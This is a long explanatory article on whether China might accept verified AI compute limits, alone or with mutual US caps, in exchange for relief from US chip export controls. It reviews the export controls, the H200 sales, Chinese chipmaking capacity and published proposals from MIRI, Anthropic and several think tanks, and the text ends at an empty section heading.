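# One-sided Chinese compute limits or mutual US–China caps in exchange for AI chip relief

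## What would be traded, and what do the two governments limit now?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on specialized computer chips, and American companies design the most capable ones. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of these chips to China. Some analysts want the United States to let China have more or better chips in exchange for limits on China's AI computing power, which inspectors would verify. In another version, American companies would face limits too. Such limits are at least conceivable because computing power, unlike an idea or a researcher's skill, comes from machines that fill large buildings and use a lot of electricity.

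### Chips, FLOP and H100-equivalents

A modern AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and a program that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Developers set the parameters through training, in which software runs examples through the model, measures how far each output is from the right one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. A large language model is trained on trillions of fragments of text.

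Almost all of this work is multiplication and addition. An ordinary processor handles many kinds of task but does only a few of these operations at once. An AI chip gives up some of that flexibility to do thousands of them in parallel, and it has very fast memory beside it to supply the numbers in time. Developers link thousands of these chips in data centers to work together on one model. "Compute" means the computing power that the chips supply.

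Running a finished model also takes compute. The model passes its input through its parameters again for each fragment of text it produces, and a popular service does this for millions of people at once. Training now also includes a good deal of running, because developers have models attempt problems repeatedly and learn from the results. A country's stock of chips therefore affects both how large a model its companies can train and how many people or automated programs can use it.

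Two units recur in proposals to limit compute. A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation on a chip, and the total number of FLOP gives the size of a training run. For a language model, engineers estimate the total by multiplying three numbers: six, the number of parameters, and the number of text fragments, or tokens, in the training data. The six has a simple origin. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model reads a token, and working out the corrections costs about twice as much as the reading. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text thus needs

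6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing capacity, unlike FLOP, which measure work done. It equals the capacity of one H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022, and it lets analysts add up chips of different kinds. At its peak, an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second on the 16-bit numbers common in training. Real training runs reach perhaps 40 percent of that peak, or about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day per chip. At that rate, training the model in the example would take one H100 nearly three thousand years, 10,000 H100s a little over 100 days, and 100,000 H100s about ten days.

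Analysts usually convert chips into H100-equivalents by arithmetic speed, which ignores differences in memory. The H20, which Nvidia designed to fit under American export limits, has about 15 percent of the H100's arithmetic speed but faster memory, and memory speed often limits how fast a chip runs a trained model. An agreement that counted an H20 as 0.15 of an H100 would understate its usefulness for that purpose. The H200, the chip at the center of the current trade dispute, would count as equal to the H100 because it has the same arithmetic speed, even though it has considerably more memory. Negotiators would have to agree on a conversion table before a ceiling in H100-equivalents had a definite meaning.

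### The two deals

In a one-sided deal, China alone accepts verified limits on compute, and the United States gives chip relief in return. Chip relief means any loosening of US controls that lets China buy or rent more capable AI chips. Mutual caps would limit compute in both countries, though the American limit could be several times the Chinese one.

| | One-sided deal | Mutual caps |
|---|---|---|
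| Whose compute comes under limits | China's | China's and the United States', at equal or different levels |
| What the limits apply to | Total capacity, single training runs, or both | The same options, in each country |
| Whose data centers inspectors check | China's | Both countries' |
| What China receives | Chip relief | Chip relief and limits on American compute |

Either deal could use a compute cap, which is a ceiling on a country's total computing capacity, or a training threshold, which is a ceiling on the FLOP in any single training run. Under a threshold alone, a country could build as many data centers as it liked, train any number of models just below the threshold, and run them for as many users as it could serve. A cap alone would barely limit the size of the largest run. A country capped at one million H100-equivalents could put all of them into a single run for 100 days.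 At 40 percent of peak speed, that run would use about 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, nearly a hundred times the example above.

To check a cap, inspectors must count chips and satisfy themselves that none are hidden. Checking a threshold is more likely to expose a company's secrets, because inspectors must learn something about what the chips are doing.

A cap would limit China's total compute, so chip relief would be worth something to Beijing only if the cap left room for the additional chips or China could use them to replace worse ones. Washington could provide relief by licensing sales of a better chip, raising the number of chips it licenses, or letting Chinese companies rent time on chips in other countries.

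### US controls since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that administers export controls, issued its first broad rule on AI chips on October 7, 2022. The rule required a license to send China any chip that exceeded set levels of both arithmetic and communication speed, and it also covered equipment for making advanced chips. Nvidia then made two models for the Chinese market with slower links between chips, the A800 and H800. The bureau rewrote its criteria in October 2023 to cover them, and Nvidia introduced the H20. The Trump administration demanded licenses for the H20 too in April 2025, but relented that summer. Trump decided in late 2025 to allow sales of the more powerful H200, according to The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks*.

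The limit was roughly the same a year later. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads Washington's relations with Beijing, said on November 20, 2026 that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under license, though few Chinese orders had come in, as AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Earlier that week the Commerce Department had also restricted Chinese companies' remote access to chips in overseas data centers.

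The executive branch made all of these changes and reversed one of them within months. A president can therefore grant chip relief quickly, and he or a successor can withdraw it just as quickly. This matters because China would have to build its industry around the limit it accepted in exchange.

The controls govern what suppliers may sell or rent to China. They don't limit the total compute China may assemble from all sources or the size of a Chinese training run. Neither government sets such limits for its own companies. According to The Straits Times, China's domestic rules cover algorithms, training data and the labeling of AI-generated content. In September 2026, Trump dismissed calls for new federal AI rules and called AI executives' requests for regulation a "hoax".

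It is harder to say how much the controls have held China back. Bessent thinks that Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind". American officials usually put Chinese AI models only some months behind. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said in 2025 that the gap was three to six months, and in 2026 the Commerce Department put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading models. Clement Delangue, who heads the AI company Hugging Face, said in August that he would not be surprised to see Chinese developers dominate the frontier by the end of 2026 or during 2027. Chinese models can be closer to the frontier than Chinese chips for several reasons. Chinese firms have bought licensed chips and rented others abroad, and smugglers have brought in an unknown number more. US officials also accuse six Chinese companies of illicit distillation, which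 means training a model on the output of a more expensive one. China's embassy in Washington called the charge "baseless".

### The summits and the AI dialogue

Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. Most of the concrete business concerned trade. Their governments set up a Board of Trade to work out tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction, and they extended their trade truce until January 10, 2027, as Ng reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

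Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led the first session of an AI dialogue in New York in September, during the eighth round of US–China economic and trade talks, according to a Chinese Commerce Ministry statement in Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. The ministry's September 24 announcement did not say what the two men had discussed, and neither does Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). UDN's later *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that the teams discussed the risks and public benefits of AI and agreed to open a channel for major incidents.

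The leaders endorsed that channel days later, at the end of Xi's three-day visit to Washington. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, but CBS News judged that the visit brought no major breakthroughs (*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House named the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence, and said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Stan called the November session the "next exchange", which is consistent with a first one in New York (*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

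Bessent described the dialogue's agenda in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York on November 10. The Treasury released his prepared text, summarized in Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgment in command of the technology, and to set up a direct line for alerting each other to serious incidents. He also told his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). ChinaTechNews noted in *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) that the dialogue came without a commitment to slow AI development. This is consistent with the agenda, since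 a government could do everything on Bessent's list without slowing its data center construction.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not undertake major military actions autonomously. Xinhua, China's state news agency, gave a looser version, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding appeared in no written statement after the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how it would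 work or who would monitor compliance. They also have yet to define a "major" military action. The understanding is a weak precedent for verified compute limits because it concerns how armed forces use AI and doesn't provide for inspections.

UDN reported that the two sides had set the next AI session for November 27. Trump and Xi then expect to meet for the fourth time at the G20 summit near Miami on December 14 and 15. The White House has chosen growth through deregulation, energy abundance and innovation as the summit's theme (Infobae, *Agenda de Sheinbaum en Miami*, 2026). In July, Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*, cited sources who saw the summit mainly as a setting for the two leaders to meet. They are likely to spend much of their time on the tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce. The mood has cooled a little since Shenzhen. On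 November 30 the US government warned American companies that doing business in China carried growing risks of prosecution, asset seizure and exit bans, according to Mediafax's *Confiscări de active, urmăriri penale și interdicții de călătorie*.

### A proposed bargain

As far as the reporting on the 2026 talks shows, neither government has publicly offered to trade chips for compute limits, and the proposal comes from outside the negotiations. American officials have ruled out chip relief, saying that export controls are not up for negotiation with China, according to the Los Angeles Times article *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China*. After Shenzhen, Bessent said that he expected no change in policy on Nvidia's exports, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

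Limits on American companies look no closer. Bessent argues that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defense against dangerous Chinese models, and Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that whoever wins superintelligence "wins". After meeting Xi in November, Trump did say that both of them wanted regulations on AI, according to a Fox News report relayed by Mint. But VOA also quotes him declaring his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, and an international cap on American compute would very likely fit that description.

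These positions may be less fixed than they sound. The Los Angeles Times reported that administration officials argued for months before the November rule, with Bessent pressing for tighter controls and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for looser ones. Trump said of the two camps, "You can't say either is wrong or right." Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told the paper that Chinese officials would certainly bring up the controls whatever the Americans said, because he sees the controls as the main obstacle to China's progress in AI.

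## Does Beijing want American chips enough to accept limits for them?

Beijing could already buy better American chips without limiting its compute, but it let its companies take very few. Trump approved the H200 for China in December 2025. By November 2026, several large Chinese companies had about 10,000 each, while hundreds of thousands more reportedly sat in storage in Hong Kong. Beijing is unlikely to accept inspectors and a compute cap in exchange for chips it turned down when they came without those conditions. But the H200 is a limited test of demand, because Washington could revoke the licenses at any time and withheld its best chips.

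### The H200 sales

The H200 was 21 months old when Trump approved its sale to China. *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China* (Phillips-Robins, 2025) says it was still about 30 percent more powerful than the best Chinese chip, Huawei's Ascend 910C. Phillips-Robins thought Trump had won nothing from China in return. He also cited an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that China would probably buy more than two million H200s within a year if Washington set no restrictions.

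In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security began to judge applications to export chips to China case by case, instead of presuming refusal, but Washington set limits. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the number sold to American customers for use in the United States, and independent US laboratories had to test the chips. Chips that entered the United States on their way to China also faced a 25 percent tariff. The US government later approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

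Beijing then held back the purchases, and Nvidia took a $400 million charge for unsold H200s in the first half of 2026. In July, Chinese officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers for training. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips, and officials wanted companies to favor Chinese chips for inference (running finished models). ByteDance and Tencent each received their first 10,000 or so chips in the weeks before August 19, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company's American license was understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland.

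CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* gives the latest count, with about 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong in November. "Several" major internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each, and small quantities had also entered China through intermediaries. On November 17, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China, but she didn't explain why.

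The figure of 600,000 comes from two unnamed people and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales of that chip generation to China for the quarter that ended on October 25, which would be $4,000 per chip for 600,000 chips. But a server with eight H200s cost about $300,000 in China a year earlier, or more than $37,000 per chip. At that price, $2.4 billion buys about 65,000 chips. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of the stockpile as sales, or the stockpile is smaller than the two people believe. Official deliveries to the mainland probably total tens of thousands of chips, in a year when ten licensed buyers could have bought up to a million.

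### Why the government and the companies differ

A Chinese AI company that is short of chips releases its models late and loses customers. Nvidia's chips are faster than Chinese ones, and most developers already know the software that runs on them. A company that buys Nvidia's chips gets the whole benefit, whereas if it buys Huawei's and helps fix their faults, its competitors benefit from the improvements too.

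The Chinese government cares more about who can cut off the supply. Washington showed the danger in 2025 when it briefly blocked the H20. Chinese officials responded by pressing companies to switch to domestic chips, and they were already doing so when the H200 arrived. American officials also gave Beijing a strong argument for keeping the chips out by being open about their aims. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* recounts that Lutnick said he wanted to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American AI stack".

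Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China's economy, also noticed that Beijing could gain chip relief by investing in its own industry, without signing an agreement. Trump's officials seemed ready to loosen the export limit as Chinese chips improved, so that American companies could keep competing in China. Each advance by Huawei would then let China buy better American chips as well.

The July guidance looks like a compromise between the two interests. Companies could train models on a limited number of H200s, while Huawei and its Chinese rivals kept the larger inference business. A compute deal would upset this balance, because the companies would get most of the benefit while the government would have to admit inspectors and accept the compute cap. The companies' complaints will therefore make Beijing more willing to accept those terms only if its leaders also fear falling behind.

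### What Chinese chipmakers can supply

TrendForce, a research firm in Taipei, projects that Chinese suppliers will take nearly 80 percent of China's AI server market in 2026. The foreign share would fall to 21 percent from 34 percent a year earlier, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026). Beijing's import limits caused part of this shift, and Chinese suppliers could dominate the market without making enough chips to meet demand.

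Huawei leads the domestic suppliers. Its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, says its Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, but Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc* notes that he gave no sales figures and that nobody has independently verified the claim. Xu concedes that each chip is weaker than its imported rivals. He also says Huawei can't make enough of them to meet domestic demand, ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* reports.

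Public estimates of Huawei's chip output are old and vary widely. For 2025, Rhodium Group cited an internal US government assessment of 200,000 Ascend chips and other projections of 700,000 or more. The higher figures included chips containing parts that Huawei had obtained from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through front companies. If every Ascend chip made that year had been a 910C, together they would have matched roughly 150,000 to 540,000 H200s. The reported stockpile in Hong Kong thus holds more computing capacity than Huawei made in 2025 on all but the highest estimates. The gap with American production was also growing. Phillips-Robins cited estimates that American firms would make at least 20 times as many chips as Chinese firms in 2025, adjusted for performance, and at least 50 times as many in 2026.

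Two bottlenecks limit China's production of AI chips. The first is SMIC, the country's leading contract chipmaker, which lacks the most advanced lithography machines and has struggled to expand its output. The second is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside an AI chip. The United States bars the three main foreign producers from selling it to China, and no Chinese company can yet make it in volume, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026). Huawei now ships memory of its own design but doesn't disclose who makes it.

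Quality is improving faster, judging by Huawei's plans. In late 2025 Huawei expected to match Nvidia's H200 only in late 2027. *Превосходство над Nvidia Blackwell?* (2026) reports that Huawei now plans to release its Ascend 960 in early 2027, with memory that moves 9.6 terabytes a second. The memory in Nvidia's B300, from the newer Blackwell generation, moves 8. The 960's faster memory would help mostly with inference. It does not make the chip as powerful as a B300 overall, and Huawei still has to manufacture the 960 in large numbers.

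Alibaba is also counting on its own chips. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in November that the chips could already train very large models and that production would ramp up in 2027 or 2028 (Ganglani, 2026, *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*). Wu plans to list the chip unit in Hong Kong, so he has a reason to praise its products.

### Is relief losing its value?

At talks on AI safety in Geneva in May 2024, Chinese officials tied progress on safety to an end to American chip controls, according to former Biden administration officials. Some analysts now propose a similar trade. But by September 2026, Beijing seemed to have dropped the demand. The controls did not come up when Bessent and He Lifeng held their first AI session, and neither government's account of the Washington summit mentioned them directly. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution attributes the change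 to China's growing confidence in its own chips.

Chinese negotiators may have stayed silent because they had little to gain by raising national security export controls, which US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the American side had taken "off the table". Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, adds that neither government wants to look as if it is making concessions. The September accounts show that Beijing would not press a request that was unlikely to succeed, but they are weak evidence that it no longer wants the chips.

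Beijing objected much more strongly in November, when Washington restricted the overseas data centers where Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips. The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures "if the US persists", according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said China needs to stop the "spiral of additional export controls", according to a syndicated report that NDTV carried. But a government may fight hard to keep the access it has and still refuse to accept limits in exchange for more. Chinese officials also regard new controls as a breach of the 2025 trade truce, so they would probably have objected even if the chips had mattered less.

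The companies' plans are better evidence of need. Moonshot AI, which rents most of its computing power abroad, expects to take a year or more between major models, instead of six months, if it loses that access entirely. Capacity inside China could not make up for the loss, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Its rival Z.AI has also delayed its next flagship model, though partly because of American companies' defenses against distillation, which chip relief would not remove.

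Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the November rule "sets everyone back in China" and would slow the training of the company's next model. James Mitchell, the chief strategy officer, saw no effect on the cloud business, which mostly runs finished models and can do so on a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips. Executives have reason to reassure investors, but both statements fit the other evidence that American chips are now most valuable to China for training.

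Spending plans also suggest that Chinese chips are not a full substitute for Nvidia's. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027 and may now move up to half of its Nvidia budget to Chinese suppliers. Alibaba and ByteDance are making similar changes, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). With a full substitute, the companies would switch suppliers and keep building at the same pace, but sources expect growth in Chinese cloud companies' total AI investment to slow, and Alibaba may lower its long-term target for data center capacity. Unofficial prices also reflect scarcity. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on the mainland, roughly three times its price a year earlier.

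### Why a cap grows more expensive for China

Chip relief gives China capacity that it could not otherwise have. A cap takes away whatever capacity it would have had above the ceiling. The value of the deal to China in any year, counting only compute, is therefore

min(cap, own capacity + relief) − own capacity,

where "own capacity" means everything China could assemble without a deal. Suppose that the cap is 4 million H100-equivalents and that relief adds 1 million. The other figures in this example are also invented.

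| Millions of H100-equivalents | Year 1 | Year 3 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's capacity without a deal | 2 | 3.5 | 6 |
| The same with relief but no cap | 3 | 4.5 | 7 |
| With relief and the cap | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| China's gain or loss | +1 | +0.5 | −2 |

The deal looks generous in the first year but would leave China with a third less capacity by the fifth. China's chipmakers would be hurt earlier, because once China reaches the ceiling, each American chip takes the place of a Chinese one instead of adding to what Huawei supplies. Beijing spent 2026 trying to avoid that dependence. Better chips under the same ceiling would still save electricity and simplify training, but Beijing would give up some of its own chip industry's growth to get those benefits.

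A ceiling that rises every year would ease the problem, and some American proposals would tie chip sales to Chinese output. But a higher ceiling is also worth less to Washington. The two governments also have different forecasts, and the more each believes its own, the harder it will be to agree on terms. If Bessent is right that Chinese chipmakers are many years behind, a cap would add little to the existing export controls, and he has no reason to offer much for it. Chinese leaders who expect their industry to catch up would see the same cap as a heavy sacrifice.

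Beijing also has reason to wait. Trump said in November that he would let Nvidia sell Blackwell chips to China in "two years or three years", because newer chips would have replaced them by then, according to The Straits Times' *Trump suggests US can sell Blackwell chips to China in future*. He did not mention compute limits as a condition. Beijing can't count on these sales, because his term ends in January 2029 and Congress is considering a bill to block them for at least 18 months. But Chinese leaders who believe him would value Blackwell chips in a deal mainly because China would get them two or three years sooner.

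That head start could still be valuable because it would cover the period before Huawei and Alibaba expect to produce far more chips. Beijing might accept a high limit on its compute in exchange for early delivery of many Blackwell chips and the overseas access that Washington restricted in November. More H200s would probably not be enough. Early delivery would matter because a later president could cancel licenses but could not easily take back chips already running in Chinese data centers.

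## Who argues for limits on China alone, for mutual caps, or for neither?

Nobody appears to have published a plan that explicitly offers China chips in return for verified limits on China alone. American analysts have proposed equal limits for both countries, tighter controls, chip sales by quota, and talks without a bargain. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) mention but reject a similar trade, in which China would restrain its open-source models (which anyone can download and modify) rather than its compute.

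This gap likely exists because analysts who mainly fear China don't want it to have the chips, while those who mainly fear AI itself want to limit American companies too, since those companies build the most capable models. Trump could have asked for limits when he approved H200 sales in December 2025. He asked for 25 percent of the revenue instead, according to FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025), a brief from a hawkish Washington think tank.

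### The same limits for both countries

The most detailed plan for mutual limits comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that warns advanced AI could cause human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They believe nobody knows how to make such a system safe, and they want a halt that could last decades.

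The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval, while smaller ones could go ahead without it. Companies could keep running the models they already had but could not use more than 10²³ FLOP to train them further. These limits are low, since developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling by mid-2025. Training the example model with 400 billion parameters would take 36 times the compute the ceiling allows.

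Any linked group of chips with a capacity of more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to sit in a declared facility under monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would own that many. The number also fits the training thresholds. Scher and colleagues assume that each chip uses fast 8-bit arithmetic at half its peak speed, which comes to about 10¹⁵ operations a second. For a hidden group of 16, reaching the ceiling would take

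10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵ × 86,400) ≈ 720 days,

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. The same group would reach the lower threshold in about a week.

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which would act only by consensus. Each country could veto decisions of the treaty's technical staff. Inspectors from both countries would also have to give written approval for every training run between the two thresholds, so either country could block a medium-sized training run in the other.

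In return, China would get almost complete chip relief. The draft would approve AI chip sales between members by default, though the technical staff would track each chip. Sales of chipmaking equipment would need the consent of both council members. Scher and colleagues treat equipment more strictly because AI chips last only a few years, but a country that built chip factories and then left the treaty could keep making chips for much longer.

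The draft also restricts research into better AI chips and better ways of making them. Nvidia and Huawei would face the same rule, but Huawei is behind and would need permission to catch up. This restriction could trouble Beijing more than the training ceiling would, because Beijing has done so much to reduce its dependence on American suppliers.

Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". Some of the lead would probably last for a while, because American companies could keep running their best models and Chinese companies could not lawfully train new ones of that size. But the United States could no longer use its much larger stock of chips to train better models. Scher and colleagues accept this because they consider even a 10 percent chance of human extinction intolerable, and because they think a Chinese company would catch up within about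 six months if the United States paused alone. Someone who puts the risk of extinction far lower, or who fears a Chinese lead more, has little reason to accept the agreement.

The drafters also concede that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to sign. MIRI's *Summary* describes a slower route. The two countries would first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure channels between senior officials and notify each other of large training runs, before starting talks on verifiable limits. The incident channel that Trump and Xi endorsed in September resembles the proposed secure channels, but neither government has agreed to announce its training runs.

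### Keeping the American lead

Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, wants Washington to widen the US lead over China in AI. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) calls for a lead of 12 to 24 months over Chinese models by 2028. To achieve this, the United States would stop chip smuggling, cut off Chinese access to offshore compute, tighten controls on chipmaking equipment and act against distillation.

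Anthropic fears that AI would let an authoritarian government repress its people without relying on large numbers of human enforcers. It also argues that a long lead would leave time for caution, because when rivals are only months apart, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly and governments hesitate to regulate. It considers such a lead achievable because, by one estimate it cites, Huawei's chips will supply only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

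A lead over China gives American companies time to be cautious, but they also compete with one another and could use that time to race among themselves. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the policy too, since it competes with Chinese developers for customers.

By September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was arguing for a worldwide slowdown. He wrote that it "will require cooperation with China", but he still wanted to keep the most advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from Chinese buyers, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). These terms are worse for Beijing than MIRI's in one respect, because China would get American restraint but no chip relief.

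Before the May summit, Chris McGuire, who led US–China AI policy on President Biden's National Security Council, argued for pressure on China. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, he estimated that China was eight months behind the United States and that much tighter controls could extend the gap to 18 or 24 months. He supported a dialogue if it dealt only with safety. He recalled that Beijing sent diplomats rather than technical experts to the 2024 talks in Geneva.

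### Does leverage favor one-sided or mutual terms?

Supporters of the controls often say that Washington must keep them until China signs an agreement. The controls make going without a deal worse for China, which gives Beijing more reason to sign. If Washington lifted them first, Chinese companies would have the chips and Beijing could refuse the limits.

This is a good argument about timing. It doesn't show which country should accept limits, because that depends on what Washington offers in return.

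In a one-sided deal, Washington would offer chips in return for limits on Chinese compute, so it would have leverage only as long as Beijing wanted the chips, and more H200s would probably not be enough to get Beijing to agree. Each delivery would also reduce that leverage, though Washington could slow the loss by releasing chips in stages. A Carnegie Endowment (2025) commentary similarly proposed exporting H200s in limited numbers and using each shipment as leverage.

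McGuire, a leading advocate of maximum pressure, expects the United States to end up making a different concession, accepting some limits of its own. He thinks that if the gap were wide and growing, Beijing would see American AI as a profound threat and would value "even modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities". The deal would be mutual but unequal, with light limits on the United States and presumably heavier ones on China.

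One weakness of his plan is that pressure might make Beijing willing to negotiate just as Washington loses interest in a deal. The further ahead the United States is, the more China gains from American restraint, but the more the United States gives up by holding back. An American government with a comfortable lead would have little reason to limit its own companies unless it feared the technology itself.

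Beijing must also believe that signing would bring relief. American officials say the controls are not up for negotiation, and McGuire wants them kept out of the AI dialogue. If China expects the controls to stay whatever it does, it has a reason to build its own chips but no reason to accept limits. Some critics of the controls add that the United States already has plenty of leverage over China and that trust is scarcer. Easing the controls might rebuild a little trust, though doing so before a deal would also give Beijing some of what it wants without getting limits in return.

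McGuire says that nobody could verify an agreement with China today. He expects better compliance once the American lead has grown, because Beijing would fear that superior American models would expose any cheating. Better models might help analysts find a hidden data center, but they would not give inspectors access to it.

The leverage argument therefore supports holding back chip relief under either deal. It supports one-sided terms only if China would accept limits in exchange for chips alone. If it wouldn't, Washington must also limit American compute or give up on an agreement.

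### Selling chips by ratio

Washington could also limit China's gains from American chips without asking for its consent. Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026), in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, would allow sales only of chips that perform no better than those Chinese companies can make in commercial quantities. They would then cap the number of chips to preserve a chosen ratio between American and Chinese compute:

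permitted sales = (US compute ÷ target ratio) − China's existing compute.

Suppose the United States has 100 units of compute and China has 10. At a target of 8 to 1, China could have 12.5 units, so American companies could sell it 2.5. At 9 to 1, they could sell it about 1.1. At 10 to 1, the minimum ratio that Representative John Moolenaar has proposed, they could sell it nothing until American compute grew. Phillips-Robins and Tan suggest 8 or 9 to 1, and they put the actual ratio in early 2026 between 9 and 12 to 1. By contrast, they estimate that the January limit on H200 sales could let China buy as many as two million of the chips.

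This approach is attractive because the United States can carry it out alone and adjust it every year. But the formula controls only what American companies add, while a signed cap would cover Chinese chips too. In the 8-to-1 example, if China reached 13 units by itself, American sales would stop, but the formula would not prevent China from going on to 20.

Washington would also have to estimate China's compute without inspectors. Phillips-Robins and Tan cite estimates of Huawei's 2025 output alone that differ by a factor of four. Chips sold based on a bad estimate would keep working for years.

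It's also unclear whether the chips would sell. The H200 outperforms Huawei's 910C, so it would fail the quality test for now. Chinese companies short of compute might still want weaker American chips, but Beijing held back even the H200 and has less reason to admit a chip no better than Huawei's.

### Talking without a binding deal

R Street, a free-market think tank in Washington, welcomes dialogue with China but opposes any agreement that would constrain American AI development. Its paper *AI Dialogue with China* bases this case on two treaties that failed. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the major naval powers' battleships, but Japan withdrew from the system in 1934 and began building freely after the other navies had spent years planning around the limits. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly built one of the largest biological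 weapons programs in history. R Street expects AI agreements to be prone to both kinds of failure because "there is no equivalent of naval tonnage".

Nobody can measure how capable a model is by counting its parameters, but compute is easier to measure. Inspectors could count chips in H100-equivalents, an imperfect measure, much as tonnage was for warships. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, so its failure is better evidence against unverified promises than against verified limits. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty as a precedent because it made the powers scrap dozens of large ships.

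Japan's exit is still a serious warning, because a country that left a compute agreement would already have its data centers and could start a large training run at once. MIRI's draft requires 12 months' notice of withdrawal, but a government determined to get ahead might not give it.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment also doubts that binding limits are possible now. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), he proposes that each country make its own AI safer for its own reasons, whatever the other does, and that their officials meet to compare threats and testing methods. He would probably want even an adversary to adopt a technique that made a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable. MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings, endorse the same approach and would keep both export controls and China's open-source policy out of the talks.

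Sheehan strongly objects to trading safety work for chips, because safety problems keep changing and a government that tackled them only as a concession would do it half-heartedly. He would walk away from talks if Chinese officials wanted only that trade. His objection is convincing for safety testing, where a reluctant company can follow the procedure without learning anything. It is weaker against a compute cap, because inspectors can count chips even if the government that owns them is insincere.

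Parallel action requires little from either government and could begin at once. But it leaves both free to build as many data centers as they like, and Sheehan acknowledges that it "might well prove insufficient".

### What Chinese scholars and officials object to

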